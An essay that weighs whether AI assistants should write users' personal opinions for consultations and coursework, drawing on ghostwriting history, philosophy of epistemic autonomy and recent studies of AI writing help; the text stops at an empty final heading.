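# Should an AI assistant write a user's personal opinions for them?

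## What is being asked, and what an assistant can do about it

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are chatbots built on language models, programs that produce text in response to typed requests. People use them to draft emails, reports and essays, including some text they will present as their own view, such as an opinion on a local plan, a personal reflection for a course, a survey answer or the reason for a vote. A first-person statement is a text that readers will take as the user's own view, reflection, testimony or choice. People disagree about what an assistant should do when a user requests one. Some think it should write what the user asked for, some think it should first find out what the user thinks, and others think certain statements should come from the person alone.

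Suppose a city is considering closing its main street to cars and has invited residents to comment. One resident types into a chat assistant: "Write my opinion on closing Main Street to cars, for the city consultation." The resident has not said whether they favour the closure, whether they drive, or whether they run a shop on the street. The assistant can write three good paragraphs in a few seconds, but it would have to supply the opinion itself.

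### How much the user supplies

The request would look quite different if the resident had typed a little more. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on political opinion writing in which writers gave an AI model one of three things: a rating of agreement from 0 to 100, at least two reasons in bullet points, or a full paragraph of at least a hundred words. Even the rating alone gives a stance (how far a person is for or against a proposition). The street request contains less than that, so it needs its own row.

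| What the resident supplies | For example | What the assistant has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Only the topic | "Write my opinion on closing Main Street to cars" | Stance, reasons and wording |
| A stance | "I'm against it" | Reasons and wording |
| Bullet points | "Against. The bus would lose its stop. My mother can't walk far." | Wording, order, emphasis |
| A full draft | Three paragraphs of the resident's own | Corrections and changes of phrase |

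The rows in the table are less distinct than they look. An assistant that has to turn two bullet points into a respectable full-page letter will probably invent a reason the user did not supply, such as one about air quality or trade. Invented reasons can appear in any row, including the last if the user asks for an "improved" version and gets a new argument along with the better sentences. Still, the amount of input matters. In the experiment, readers' impressions of the writer shifted roughly half as much when the model started from a full paragraph as when it started from a rating.

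### How many people do this

OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that more than a billion people now use ChatGPT and that its three leading uses are writing, practical guidance and information-seeking. Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports a rise from about a third in 2024, though Pew worded the earlier question differently. Röttger and colleagues put the number of people who use AI to draft and refine text in the hundreds of millions.

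*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) is still the most detailed account of what users ask for. The researchers ran automated classifiers on one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations on ChatGPT's consumer plans. Writing made up 24% of messages in July 2025, down from 36% a year earlier, but total messages grew more than fivefold, so the amount of writing still rose considerably. With about 2.6 billion messages a day, that 24% is roughly 600 million writing messages daily. Writing was also the largest use at work, at about 40% of work-related messages, and it was still more common at work than elsewhere in OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which runs to September 2026.

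Chatterji and colleagues classed about two-thirds of the writing messages as requests to modify text that the user had provided, and one-third as requests for something new. The share that started from the user's own prose is probably somewhat below two-thirds, because their modification group covers editing or critiquing, translation, and "argument or summary generation". A request to argue for the street closure could easily fall into the last of these, even if the resident had written nothing. A follow-up message such as "make it shorter", about a letter the assistant had just written, might also count as editing.

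Anthropic's June Economic Index report (2026) addresses a slightly different question because it classifies conversations by what they produce. Written deliverables such as documents and presentations account for about a third of conversations in Claude's chat product and in Cowork, its product for longer tasks. Documents and reports alone make up 15%. In these products, the median conversation that produces a blog post or article takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, which works much more independently, the median session that produces one contains a single human prompt. The amount of human input for similar requests therefore varies widely by product.

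In the Anthropic data, Claude's answers generally read about one year of education above the user's prompt, but for blogs and academic papers the gap is close to zero. Anthropic suggests that users may be pasting in drafts or source material already written in the register they want. On a much smaller scale, *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) logged what participants asked of an AI tool while writing short stories. Editing made up 38% of requests and full drafts 30%. Requests for help with fiction are a poor guide to requests for help with letters to the council, but the split between editing and drafting is more even than the ChatGPT figures would suggest.

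These numbers don't measure how often people make requests like the resident's. One of the 24 categories that Chatterji and colleagues used is "personal writing or communication", the second most common kind of writing, after editing. It would include both a birthday message and a submission to a planning committee.

### What kind of statement it is

Requests also differ in what the user claims in the finished text. In an opinion, the resident says what they think should happen. If the assistant guesses a stance, and the resident reads the letter, thinks about it and agrees, then the letter is accurate, even though the resident formed the view after the letter was written. Accepting a text as one's own view in this way is called endorsement, and much of the debate is about how far it can resolve the problems with an assistant supplying the opinion.

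Agreeing with the sentiment of a draft cannot make its testimony true. If an assistant writes "A delivery van nearly hit my daughter outside the bakery last spring" for a resident, that sentence is either true or false before the resident reads it. Reflections are similar to testimony because they also report something that happened. A nursing student who hands in a page on how a hospital placement changed their idea of the job is reporting their own thinking, and the teacher presumably set the exercise so that the student would do that thinking. A vote is different because it is a choice that officials count, and some people would keep assistants away from votes for that reason alone.

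One letter can contain several of these. The resident asked for an opinion, but a persuasive opinion about a street tends to open with something like "As someone who walks here every day", which is testimony. An assistant that knows nothing about the resident has an even chance of guessing their stance, but is much less likely to guess the details of their life correctly.

### Author and principal

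This matters because writing for other people is sometimes improper and sometimes fine, and a distinction from the sociologist Erving Goffman helps explain why. In *Footing* (1979, reprinted in *Forms of Talk*, 1981), he argued that the ordinary notion of a "speaker" is too coarse because it combines three roles. The animator produces the words, by voice or by hand; the author chooses them; and the principal is the person whose position they express. Goffman used "footing" to cover many other things too, but Sidnell, in *Reframing Footing*, takes this division of the speaker to be the core of the idea.

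In most conversation one person fills all three roles, but institutions routinely separate them. *The Fabricated Front* (2026), a paper on AI in the workplace, gives the example of a press secretary, who animates words that speechwriters composed on behalf of an office. Nobody feels deceived, because everybody knows how press offices work. The paper argues that AI brings the same separation into ordinary settings, where readers have no sign of it and assume that the sender chose the words. A city official who opens the resident's letter is in that position.

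So far the assistant is a cheap ghostwriter, but the two can differ in where the position comes from. A ghostwriter is an author without being a principal. The client has a view, or at least a record of past views, and the ghostwriter finds words for it, usually after a conversation. Human ghostwriters sometimes go further. A minister's speechwriter may well settle the line on some minor question of fisheries policy without asking. But that writer can draw on the party's programme and ten years of the minister's speeches, and the minister would notice a bad mistake. In the street example the assistant has only one sentence to work from, which does not mention a view.

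Who counts as the principal of the resident's letter depends on how the term is defined. The EMCA Wiki, a reference site for researchers who study conversation, describes the principal as the one whose ideas, beliefs or sentiments the utterance expresses. *The Fabricated Front* defines it as the one whose position the utterance establishes. The press secretary's employer fits both definitions, but the resident may fit only the second. By submitting the letter, the resident publicly takes on its position, and a neighbour could fairly hold them to it. Yet the letter may express no belief that anybody held when it was written. Nor is the assistant the principal, since it does not live in the city and will not answer for the letter. Someone who thinks public commitment is what matters will find little wrong with this, while someone who thinks the city wanted to learn what its residents already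 believe will find a lot wrong with it.

### Autocomplete and chat

The example assumes a chat assistant, which returns a whole text on request. Much AI writing help works differently, such as the autocomplete tools in email programs and word processors, which suggest a few words or a sentence as the user types. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, studied such a tool by interviewing 19 people over replays of their own writing sessions and analysing the logs of 1,291 sessions. Suggestions appeared after a pause in typing, typically of two seconds, and the writer could accept, edit or ignore them. The researchers had set the model to favour one side of the question of whether social media is good for society.

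Writers often began weighing a suggestion before they had worked out their own idea, and then built on the suggestion. Suppose the resident types "Closing Main Street would" and stops to think about the bus route. The tool suggests "make the area safer for families". This is sensible, so the resident accepts it and writes the next sentence about families rather than the bus route. Bhat and colleagues found that writers felt fully in control because they could always change the text.

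With autocomplete, the user has to start writing, and the tool can supply a stance one phrase at a time, with no obvious point at which it might stop and ask what the user thinks. A chat assistant can ask right after the request, but it can also write everything at once. Findings about one kind of tool may therefore not carry over to the other, and the boundary between them is blurring. *From Crafting Text to Crafting Thought* (2026), a paper on AI writing support, notes that many chat products now include a "canvas" mode in which users edit and rewrite a document beside the conversation.

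### Five responses

The assistant could write the resident's letter at once. It would pick a side, most likely without saying so, and produce something like "I support closing Main Street to cars, because it would make the centre safer and quieter." It might add a line at the end saying it had assumed support and could argue the opposite. It might also try to avoid picking a side by writing a balanced letter about the merits of both. But ambivalence is also a stance (it is the midpoint of the scale that Röttger and colleagues used), and a balanced letter would represent a resident who is furious about the plan no better.

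The assistant could let the resident choose a side by writing three short letters, one for the closure, one against it, and one for a trial on weekends only. But the reasons in all three would still be the assistant's, and a resident whose actual worry is wheelchair access might settle for whichever letter came closest to it.

An assistant that asks first draws out the user's stance and reasons before drafting anything. It might ask the resident, "Are you for or against the closure, and how would it affect you?" One such question moves the resident down two rows of the table. The assistant could also continue like an interviewer, probing each reason the resident gives. Some writing tools already use Socratic questions to make writers think harder about what they mean, but according to *From Crafting Text to Crafting Thought*, most systems generate or edit text for the user.

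A draft with gaps is a compromise between writing and asking. The resident gets a letter with an opening, a reference to the plan and a polite close, and blanks for their side, their main reason and some experience of the street. The assistant invents nothing, and the resident can see exactly what is missing and that the hard part is left to them.

Finally, the assistant could decline, telling the resident that the city is asking for their own view and that the assistant would rather not make one up. It could still explain what the plan involves, set out what people on each side say about it, or correct a letter that the resident writes.

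An assistant can easily combine these responses by writing a draft and asking a question underneath it, which the resident can ignore if the assistant guessed right. The choice between them matters less for some requests than for others. A resident who pastes in three paragraphs and asks for help with the spelling has already given their stance, and asking for it again would only irritate them. The disagreement is sharpest over requests like the one about Main Street, where the user wants a finished opinion and has supplied only the topic.

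## The case for writing the opinion as asked

An assistant that immediately writes the Main Street letter treats the resident as an adult with a job to get done. Defenders of this response point out that lawyers, secretaries and articulate friends have always written things for others to sign. They argue that a statement belongs to whoever endorses it and is prepared to answer for it, so if the resident does both, the city has the resident's opinion and it hardly matters who chose the sentences.

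Other fields already treat authorship partly as taking responsibility for a text. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a non-fiction author takes responsibility for the work as well as originating it. Hurshman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Authorship without writing* that the senior author of a scientific paper may write none of it, but guides the project, decides its scope and vouches for the result. They argue that a researcher who has a language model draft a whole paper can, under specific conditions, be its author in the same sense.

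Defenders also argue that respecting users means helping them without first asking for proof of reflection. Cities don't ask residents who write unaided whether they have thought hard about the plan, and plenty of those residents repeat what a neighbour told them. An assistant that required such proof would hold its users to a standard that nobody else has to meet. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's account of how it wants its model to behave, Askell and Carlsmith count paternalism among the faults to avoid.

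### Speechwriters, form letters and greeting cards

Writing for other people is a very old practice. *Ghostwriting and the Ethics of Authenticity* (Knapp and Hulbert, 2017) describes how Lysias wrote speeches for others in Athens in the fifth century BC, mostly for litigants in criminal cases. It also describes how President Kennedy dictated his 1961 inaugural address from an early draft by his speechwriter, Ted Sorensen. Sorensen had based parts of that draft on Kennedy's campaign speeches, most of which the two had written together. He thought it was unclear who deserved credit for the address and that it should stay unclear. Few people conclude that Kennedy didn't mean what he said because Sorensen helped write it.

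Lawyers also write for witnesses. An affidavit is sworn testimony in the first person, and the witness's lawyer often writes it. Justice Robert Jackson of the US Supreme Court observed in a dissent that the usual affidavit does not disclose this. He disapproved of ghostwriting and called it "a type of counterfeiting" in the same opinion, as Grimm (2022) recounts in *Ghostwriting as a Critical Lens*, a dissertation critical of the practice.

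People without staff also use other people's words. Supporters of a campaign group sign and send its prewritten letters to legislators. Americans buy around 6.5 billion greeting cards a year, according to a trade association figure reported in Pacific Standard, and many buyers only sign them. Hallmark's founder, J.C. Hall, thought cards gave "less articulate people" a way to express their affection, according to a passage quoted in The Michigan Daily.

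Until recently, ordinary people could not afford to have a text written specifically for them. Anderson (2026) reports in *What if I told you the 'AI slop' debate was over 100 years old?* that high-end ghostwriters charge mid-six-figure sums, and she describes chatbots as a ghostwriter for the masses. This gives defenders of the practice a good argument from fairness. If a minister may send the city a letter that an aide wrote, it is hard to see why a shop assistant should have to struggle to write one alone.

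These precedents don't all support the same conclusion, though. A person who sends a form letter has chosen which campaign to support, and people on the other side don't send it. A card buyer already feels the affection and picks a verse that fits, and the recipient can see that a company printed it. The ghostwriter for Izzy Paskowitz, a surfer whose book Michigan Public (2014) covered, spent a year interviewing him and learned to surf. Paskowitz said of the book, "It is my voice. It is my words." The ghostwriter in the Royal Literary Fund's *Confessions of a ghostwriter* is less sure, and says that the ghost has to create an apparently authentic voice, much as a novelist does. Paskowitz's claim is still reasonable, because the stories were his and he could tell whether the book had them right.

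### What critics of ghostwriting object to

In *The Rise of Writing* (2015), which Grimm quotes, the literacy scholar Deborah Brandt says ghostwriting depends on "the elaborate borrowing and lending of status". Readers respect people who write well, and a ghostwriter's client gets that respect. The client also saves the time that writing takes, and often gets credit for spending it anyway. An official who receives three careful paragraphs about Main Street may well assume the resident spent an evening writing them, and may give the letter more weight for that reason.

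Brandt largely leaves the ethics aside, as Grimm notes, but the communication scholar Ernest Bormann addressed them in a 1961 article that Knapp and Hulbert discuss. He argued that a candidate whose speech shows quiet humour and a subtle mind should have those qualities, and that the speech is deceitful if they belong to the speechwriters instead. This is a serious charge against candidates, because voters are judging the person. It has less force against the resident, because the city is deciding about a street and has little reason to care whether the people who live near it have these qualities.

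Knapp and Hulbert propose questions to ask about each case, including why the client used a ghostwriter, whose interests are at stake, and whether the audience would feel misled if it knew. The last question is useful when an assistant writes a resident's letter to an official. The official probably wouldn't mind learning that the assistant had worded the resident's real objections. But an official who learned that the resident had no objections until the assistant produced some would react differently, and might reasonably wonder how many other letters were like that.

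A common defence from public relations has the same limit. Patricia Parsons, whose book on public relations ethics Grimm criticises, argues that the client has authorized the ghostwriter's words and that they express the client's ideas. Grimm regards this as a verbal trick. Parsons's argument seems sound enough for a client who has ideas, but the resident who typed only a topic has authorized the words without supplying the ideas.

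### Who goes unheard without help

The defenders' best argument is probably that AI gives access to people who hold a definite view but cannot put it in a form that institutions take seriously. *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026), an interview study of long-term users of language models, includes a doctoral student whose first language is Burmese. The student says that before AI, people in Burma who had good ideas but no English could not express them. Now, the student says, they can write "in our own culture, in our own style" and ask ChatGPT to make the result digestible for a global audience.

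There is some evidence from scientific publishing that writers in this position do use the help. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) compared papers written with language models to unassisted papers from before and after the models became available. The biggest difference was that the assisted papers had a higher share of first authors at institutions outside the English-speaking world. This doesn't show that those researchers published more or found more readers than they otherwise would have, since some of them might have paid an editor instead. *Large language models reshape the language of science* (2025) finds that assistance may help non-native speakers match the compressed style of current scientific English, and warns that this could entrench that style as a test of who counts as a proper scientist.

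*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), a paper on AI in public deliberation, argues that official forums favour formal reasoning over stories and that language models can turn stories into formal reasoning. Suppose a resident writes to a city consultation, "My mother can't walk far and the bus stops right there." The assistant can turn this into a paragraph about access for people with limited mobility, which a planning officer can compare with the relevant policy. The paper gives no results from such a forum, but the mechanism is plausible, and the new paragraph still makes the resident's point.

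In all these examples the person has something to say but lacks the language for it, which supports help with wording but doesn't obviously support an assistant that supplies the opinion. Defenders can also argue that for someone who writes with great effort, answering an assistant's questions is more writing. A person who types by eye movement may find it much easier to accept or reject a finished draft than to explain a position to a chatbot. Guessing first may therefore be more considerate, particularly if the assistant has something to base the guess on. *I, Robot* (2025) describes, in the first person, a communication aid whose model was trained on the user's own past messages. That makes the aid more like the minister's speechwriter than like a chat assistant with no prior information about the resident. The paper also reports warnings from others that language models in such aids can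 make it unclear who is speaking.

The people with the strongest claim to help are often the least able to check what the assistant writes. *A Multilingual Human Annotated Corpus of Original and Easy-to-Read Texts* (2026) cites a UNESCO figure of about 750 million adults who cannot read or have low literacy. It argues that people with reading difficulties become largely invisible to democratic processes because, without accessible information, they do not formulate their needs. Someone who cannot easily read a page of fluent official prose could still sign it, but they would be relying on the assistant to have got their view right. A short draft in plain words, or one the assistant reads aloud in the user's first language, would be easier for them to adopt as their own.

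### Who is speaking when the assistant writes "I believe"

An assistant that writes "I believe the closure would hurt older people" in a resident's letter is not lying, even if it has no such belief. To lie, it would have to put the claim forward as true on its own account, and the "I" in the letter refers to the resident. The resident asked for the letter, knows where it came from, and is not misled about the assistant's own opinion. Similarly, an interpreter who translates a witness's "I saw him" into English is not claiming to have seen anyone. Askell and Carlsmith call this kind of sentence a performative assertion, one that both parties know is not a direct expression of the speaker's own views, and exempt it from the honesty rules they set for Claude.

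The honesty argument covers only the resident and the assistant. The official who reads the letter never agreed to treat it as a performance. The official takes "I believe" as the resident's sincere statement, which it became when the resident sent it. If the resident does believe it, the official has learned something true, but if not, the assistant has helped to create a false belief without telling a lie. Whether the official is misled therefore depends on whether the resident adopted the letter's opinion as their own, which the honesty argument cannot establish. Askell and Carlsmith accept that their honesty rules cover only Claude's own assertions, and they leave help that might mislead other people to the rules on avoiding harm.

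Speechwriters have usually answered this worry by comparing themselves to lawyers. Robert Oliver, who wrote for South Korean officials for 14 years, told an interviewer that lawyers defend clients they think guilty because everyone deserves the best case that can be made for them. He applied this even to someone writing for a member of the American Nazi Party, saying that the speaker would be unethical but the ghostwriter would not. That may be too lenient on the ghostwriter. The comparison also fits an assistant badly when the user has given only a topic. A lawyer can argue for a plea they privately doubt, but the client has chosen that plea, whereas this user hasn't told the assistant what position to take.

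### When the user had no view to adopt

People can adopt a text as their own without reading it beforehand. Knapp and Hulbert tell of the chief executive of a $50 billion company who gave a thoughtful speech on ethics to a room of business leaders. Her speechwriter afterwards apologised for her delivery, explaining that he had finished late and she had not seen the text before. Warren Harding also gave a speech he had not read beforehand, during the 1920 US presidential campaign. Partway through, he found that he disagreed with it, and told the crowd that he had not written it and did not believe what he had just said.

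Harding at least had opinions of his own to compare with the text. A resident who has never thought about the closure has nothing to check the letter against, and may agree simply because it reads well. The feeling of agreement is weak evidence here. The writers Bhat and colleagues interviewed felt in control while building on the autocomplete's suggestions, and people who receive AI drafts of their opinions tend to like them and change little. People can also claim a text without feeling that it is theirs. *AnchoredAI* (2025), a paper on a writing tool, summarises research in which people felt less ownership as the AI contributed more, but still called themselves the authors.

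One of the defenders' replies is that people who make short requests usually have a view already. Most people who seek out a consultation on a street, for example, have a view about the street, but they leave it out of the request because they are in a hurry or assume the assistant will work it out. If the draft takes the wrong side, they will notice at once and say so, and the assistant can easily write another.

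Another argument is that people form many opinions by reacting to a text. A union member reads the branch's motion and finds that she supports it. Someone with no settled view on interest rates reads two columnists and finds that he disagrees with one of them. Few people work out a political position from scratch, so it would be odd to demand this only of people who use an assistant. This is right, but the union member knows who wrote the motion and what they want, and the newspaper reader saw two columns. The resident sees only one letter, already written in the first person, when they most want to be finished.

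If the resident would not have sent a letter arguing the opposite, they have exercised some judgement, and the opinion is theirs even if they formed it ten minutes ago. If they would have sent whichever letter the assistant wrote, it carries no information about what they think. Suppose a hundred residents each type only the topic. Sixty have a view, split evenly, and correct any draft that gets it wrong. The other forty send whatever they receive. The city counts 70 letters for closures and 30 against if the assistant's drafts support them by default, and the reverse if the drafts oppose them. These numbers are invented, and forty is probably too many, but even a few such letters would matter in a close consultation if most residents used the same assistant.

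The defenders also say that low-stakes opinions need no deliberation. Nobody should have to search their conscience before telling a hotel that the breakfast was fine. The argument works for the hotel and for much else that people write in a day, but it assumes that the value lies in the finished text. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) distinguishes this from the value of the process, such as the exercise of judgement and self-expression. Nobody will act on the nursing student's page about a hospital placement, but a student who merely agrees with a page the assistant wrote has missed the purpose of the exercise. The argument is also harder to apply to the letters about Main Street, because one letter among hundreds matters little to the resident who sends it, but all of them together may settle what happens to the street.

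### Words, reasons and stance

The case for writing the opinion as asked is strongest when the user delegates only the wording. A resident who supplies a side and some reasons has done the part that the city needs, and the precedents from Lysias to the Burmese student all apply. The case is weaker when readers want the writer to have made the effort. In 2023 Vanderbilt University sent its students a message about a fatal shooting on another campus, with a note in tiny type that it had paraphrased ChatGPT. Anderson quotes a student who saw "a sick and twisted irony" in having a computer write about community. Disclosing the use of ChatGPT did not help, because the complaint was that nobody had taken the trouble to write the message. An essay from the Prindle Institute (2025) explains that a sympathy message shows the recipient that someone took a moment to think of them, which is not the purpose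 of a letter to the planning department.

Delegating reasons is harder to judge. A person can firmly oppose the closure but struggle to say why, and an assistant may suggest the reason they couldn't put into words. They can also reject the suggestion, since most people can tell whether a reason moves them or merely sounds respectable. The risk falls on the reader, who uses the reasons to decide what to do. If fifty opponents send letters about air quality because the assistant suggested it, the city may commission an air study when the bus stop was what bothered them. Some reasons are also testimony, which the user has to check for truth. Anderson notes that Kristi Noem, the former US homeland security secretary, blamed her ghostwriter for a passage in her memoir indicating that she had met Kim Jong Un.

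Anderson describes a nineteenth-century case in which a sculptor went to court to rebut the claim that his assistant had made his sculptures. The judge said that some mechanical help was acceptable but that past a certain point it became dishonest, and he had the sculptor make a bust on the spot. The resident would face a similar test if a neighbour at the council meeting asked why they opposed the plan. A resident who had delegated only the wording could answer easily, and one who had taken a reason from the assistant and thought it over probably could too. A resident who had let the assistant choose the side might need to consult the letter to answer.

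The argument is weakest when the user leaves the stance to the assistant, but it still holds if no reader will take the text for anyone's real opinion, as with a practice speech for a debating club. It may also hold when the user knowingly defers to someone else. A resident who types "say whatever the disability group is saying, I trust them on this" has no worked-out view of the closure but has decided whom to follow, and the assistant can find out what the group thinks.

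## The case for asking the user first

People who want the assistant to ask first think an opinion belongs to a person only if the person holds it because of things that matter to them, and would change it if those things changed. On this view, agreeing with a finished letter isn't enough to make its opinion the resident's own.

Suppose the city announces that buses will still run along Main Street after it closes to cars. A resident who opposed the plan because of the bus stop would probably change their mind, but one who signed a letter about air quality because it read well would not know whether the news should affect their opinion.

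The "only if" is a little too strong, because many people have firm opinions that they can't defend on the spot, and it would be odd to say those opinions aren't theirs. But a letter to a consultation usually gives reasons, and the official who reads it will assume they are the writer's. Without finding out the user's reasons, the assistant could get them right only by luck.

### Thinking for oneself

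In *What Is Enlightenment?* (1784), Kant complained that most people live in a "self-imposed nonage", meaning that they remain minors by choice. They can use their own understanding but lack the courage or energy to do so without guidance. His examples of such guidance are "a book that thinks for me", a pastor who acts as a conscience, and a physician who prescribes a diet. A chat assistant that supplies opinions on request would fit this list.

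Kant allowed a pastor to preach church doctrine he does not fully believe, because the pastor is speaking on the church's orders. But he argued that when the same pastor writes for the public as a scholar, he should speak for himself. In Goffman's terms, the church is the principal of the sermon and the pastor is the principal of the essay. The resident has no such office, and the city has asked for the resident's own opinion, so the exemption for sermons would not cover their letter.

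In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argued that adopting an opinion whose grounds don't convince one's own reason is likely to weaken that reason, because mental powers, like muscles, are "improved only by being used". It would take experiments to show whether writing with AI has this effect, and one letter about a street would make little difference either way.

Mill also accepted that custom is evidence of what other people have learned and deserves some deference. But he argued that a sound custom may still not suit a particular person, because customs are made for "customary circumstances". Similarly, an assistant that knows only the letter's topic has to write it for a typical resident. That resident may well gain from a quieter street, but the user may have a mother who can't walk far.

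### When relying on others is rational

The obvious reply is that nobody can think everything through alone. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, called the ideal of always thinking for oneself "romantic" and said that it makes people's beliefs worse, leaving them crude and untested. He believed that smoking causes lung cancer, for example, without having the evidence himself. He also described a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the experiment alone.

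Hardwig argued that a layperson can have good reason to believe a claim without having the evidence for it, if they have good reason to believe that an expert has that evidence. This is epistemic dependence, or relying on another's knowledge or judgement for one's beliefs. Its opposite, epistemic autonomy, is reaching one's views through one's own reasoning. Hardwig thought a sensible person chooses where to be autonomous and depends on others for the rest.

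This seems right about much of what the resident needs to know. If traffic engineers find that the closure would double the traffic on the next street, the resident should probably believe them, and the assistant can report what they found. But the argument does not extend to the resident's stance. Hardwig held that a chain of deference has to end with someone who has the evidence, and the resident is the one who has the evidence about what they think of Main Street. If the resident relies on the assistant for an opinion while the assistant is guessing at the resident's, the chain never reaches anyone with that evidence.

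### Why borrowed moral opinions seem worse

The closure also raises the moral question of how much inconvenience some people should bear for the benefit of others. Many philosophers find something odd about borrowing answers to moral questions. In an example from Alison Hills's *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Eleanor enjoys eating meat but realises that it raises moral issues. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a reliable friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. It would not seem odd if she had asked the friend a factual question, such as whether animals can suffer.

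Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, explains the difference by distinguishing moral knowledge from moral understanding. Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong, but understanding why would take six abilities. She would need to follow an explanation, give one in her own words, draw the conclusion from the reason, identify the reason for the conclusion, and do the last two in a similar case. People develop these abilities through practice, so a friend cannot simply pass them on. Hills does not object to advice that a person weighs critically.

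An assistant's draft usually gives reasons, so it falls somewhere between Eleanor's case and advice. If a resident reads "I oppose the closure because older people rely on the bus", understands the point and could explain it to a neighbour, they would do well on Hills's test. Her account is therefore a much stronger objection to signing a draft without thinking about it than to drafting itself.

Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, denies that moral questions are special. She describes a couple who wonder whether it would be fair to ask the richer set of parents to pay more towards their wedding. They ask a friend whose judgement they trust, partly because their own interests might bias them, and there seems to be nothing wrong with that. Thinking about it further might only lead them to another biased answer. Sliwa says the trouble in Eleanor's case is that the question is controversial.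 If she had asked another equally sensible friend, she might have formed the opposite belief. Someone who asks one expert about a painting whose authenticity experts dispute has the same problem. Hills accepts that this explains part of the oddity but doubts it explains all of it.

On both accounts, the resident should not take a side merely because the assistant chose it. Street closures are controversial, and a different assistant might have argued the other way. Sliwa's point about bias is a good reason to be careful about trusting one's own reasoning on what is fair to others. It matters less in a consultation, where the city presumably wants to hear how the plan would affect residents and why they support or oppose it, even if their reasons are self-interested.

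### How an assistant can ask

The full method has six steps, though most requests need only one or two. After the resident's request about Main Street, the assistant first asks for the resident's stance: "Are you for or against closing it, or somewhere in between?" The resident types, "Against, mostly," a qualified answer that a yes-or-no question would not have captured.

The assistant then asks for reasons with the question "What would change for you if it closed?" The resident explains that the number 14 bus stops outside their mother's flat, that she can't walk far, and that the plan would move the stop. Asking about effects is probably better than asking the resident to justify their position. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) note that people left to reflect alone tend to rehearse reasons for what they already think.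 The paper cites earlier research in which people who had to explain step by step how a policy would work became less extreme and more aware of the gaps in their knowledge.

The assistant waits until after this to mention that supporters expect the road to be easier to cross and that some opponents worry about deliveries to shops. It asks whether either matters to the resident. The resident replies that their mother does hate crossing there, that they don't care about deliveries, and that they could live with the closure if the bus still came through.

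The assistant repeats this back: "So you oppose a closure that moves the stop, but would accept one that lets buses through?" The resident agrees, and adds that several of their mother's neighbours use the stop too. A misunderstanding is much easier to correct at this point than in a finished letter. The assistant then drafts the letter from the resident's points, staying close to their words, and marks anything missing.

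| When the assistant writes | The letter | What the assistant made up |
|---|---|---|
| At once | "As someone who cares about our community, I strongly support closing Main Street to cars. It would cut pollution, make the street safer for families and bring new customers to local shops." | The stance, all three reasons and the remark about caring |
| After asking | "I oppose closing Main Street if it means moving the number 14 stop. My mother and several of her neighbours use it, and she can't walk far. I would accept a closure that let buses through, and it would make the road easier to cross. [How far away would the new stop be?]" | Nothing, though the point about crossing the road began with the assistant |

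The first letter is on the wrong side, and the resident would probably notice. If the assistant had guessed "against" and written about deliveries, the mistake would have been easier to miss, because the resident began by saying they were against the plan. They might have sent that letter without mentioning the bus. The second letter also gives the city a condition it could try to meet.

The order of the steps matters because the resident has to say something before the assistant suggests anything. Mor Naaman, an information scientist at Cornell who worked on *Reactive Writers*, told Science News in *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* that he turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts, because then "at least I know that the seed [of the idea] is mine."

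Bhat and colleagues write that when the suggestion comes first, writers ask "Do I agree with this suggestion?" instead of "What do I think about this?" Agreeing is easier, and people can agree with many different suggestions. One participant accepted suggestions because they "didn't contradict what I was going to say". Another, who had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media, accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". A resident could easily copy Naaman's habit by typing two lines of their own before asking for help, and an assistant that asks first gets people without that habit to do the same.

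### Experiments on questioning and drafting

Li and colleagues ran the largest recent test of an assistant that only asks questions. They put 1,173 people in the US into 391 groups of three to discuss one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasting, work requirements for Medicaid, or live facial recognition by police. Before the discussion, some participants spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked them to state their view, separate what they knew from what they were assuming, and consider how an opponent might reason. Its replies were two or three sentences long, and it told anyone who asked for facts to look them up. Others answered the same questions from a written sheet for seven minutes, and a third set watched an unrelated video.

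The groups that had talked to the chatbot then had better discussions, scored on how well people justified their claims, how they treated opposing arguments and similar measures. Their scores were 0.31 standard deviations higher than those of the video groups and 0.27 higher than those of the written-sheet groups, which are fairly small effects. The effects came mainly from groups whose members disagreed. Because the sheet covered the same material, the benefit seems to come from having something respond to the answers. The sheet improved only the best-prepared people's contributions, which suggests that conversation is more useful for someone who, like the resident, has not yet worked out what to say.

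The same model, Gemma 4, questioned the participants and scored the discussions. The researchers checked its scores against a second model and against human judgements of 108 messages. Even so, after seven minutes with Gemma 4, participants may have picked up ways of arguing that it happens to rate highly. The experiment also measured conversation, and none of the participants received a draft.

*Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026) comes closer to the choice that the resident's assistant faces. It compares two kinds of AI help with writing about gratitude. In co-writing, the AI suggests text, and in scaffolding, it supports people in writing their own. Participants rated co-writing as more usable, but scaffolding left them with a stronger sense that a human had written the text. Co-writers who accepted more suggestions felt less ownership and control. Some said the suggestions helped when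 they were stuck, while others said the suggestions interrupted their thinking or made the writing feel less genuine.

Interviews in *PeerPen* (2026), a study of a tool for writing replies to people seeking mental health support, also support this. Participants who wrote first and revised with AI described the work as collaborative, and one called it "about a 50-50 effort". When the AI supplied the text and they edited it, several described themselves as proofreaders. But people can feel ownership without typing most of the words. *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms* (2025) cites research in which ownership also depended on who led the writing process. The resident who answered the assistant's questions typed only a few sentences but decided everything the letter argues.

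These studies give some support to asking first, but they are about gratitude, peer support and group discussion, and none tested it on letters like the resident's. A text can also feel like the user's own without being accurate. The studies also suggest that many users will find being asked first less convenient.

### What questions cost

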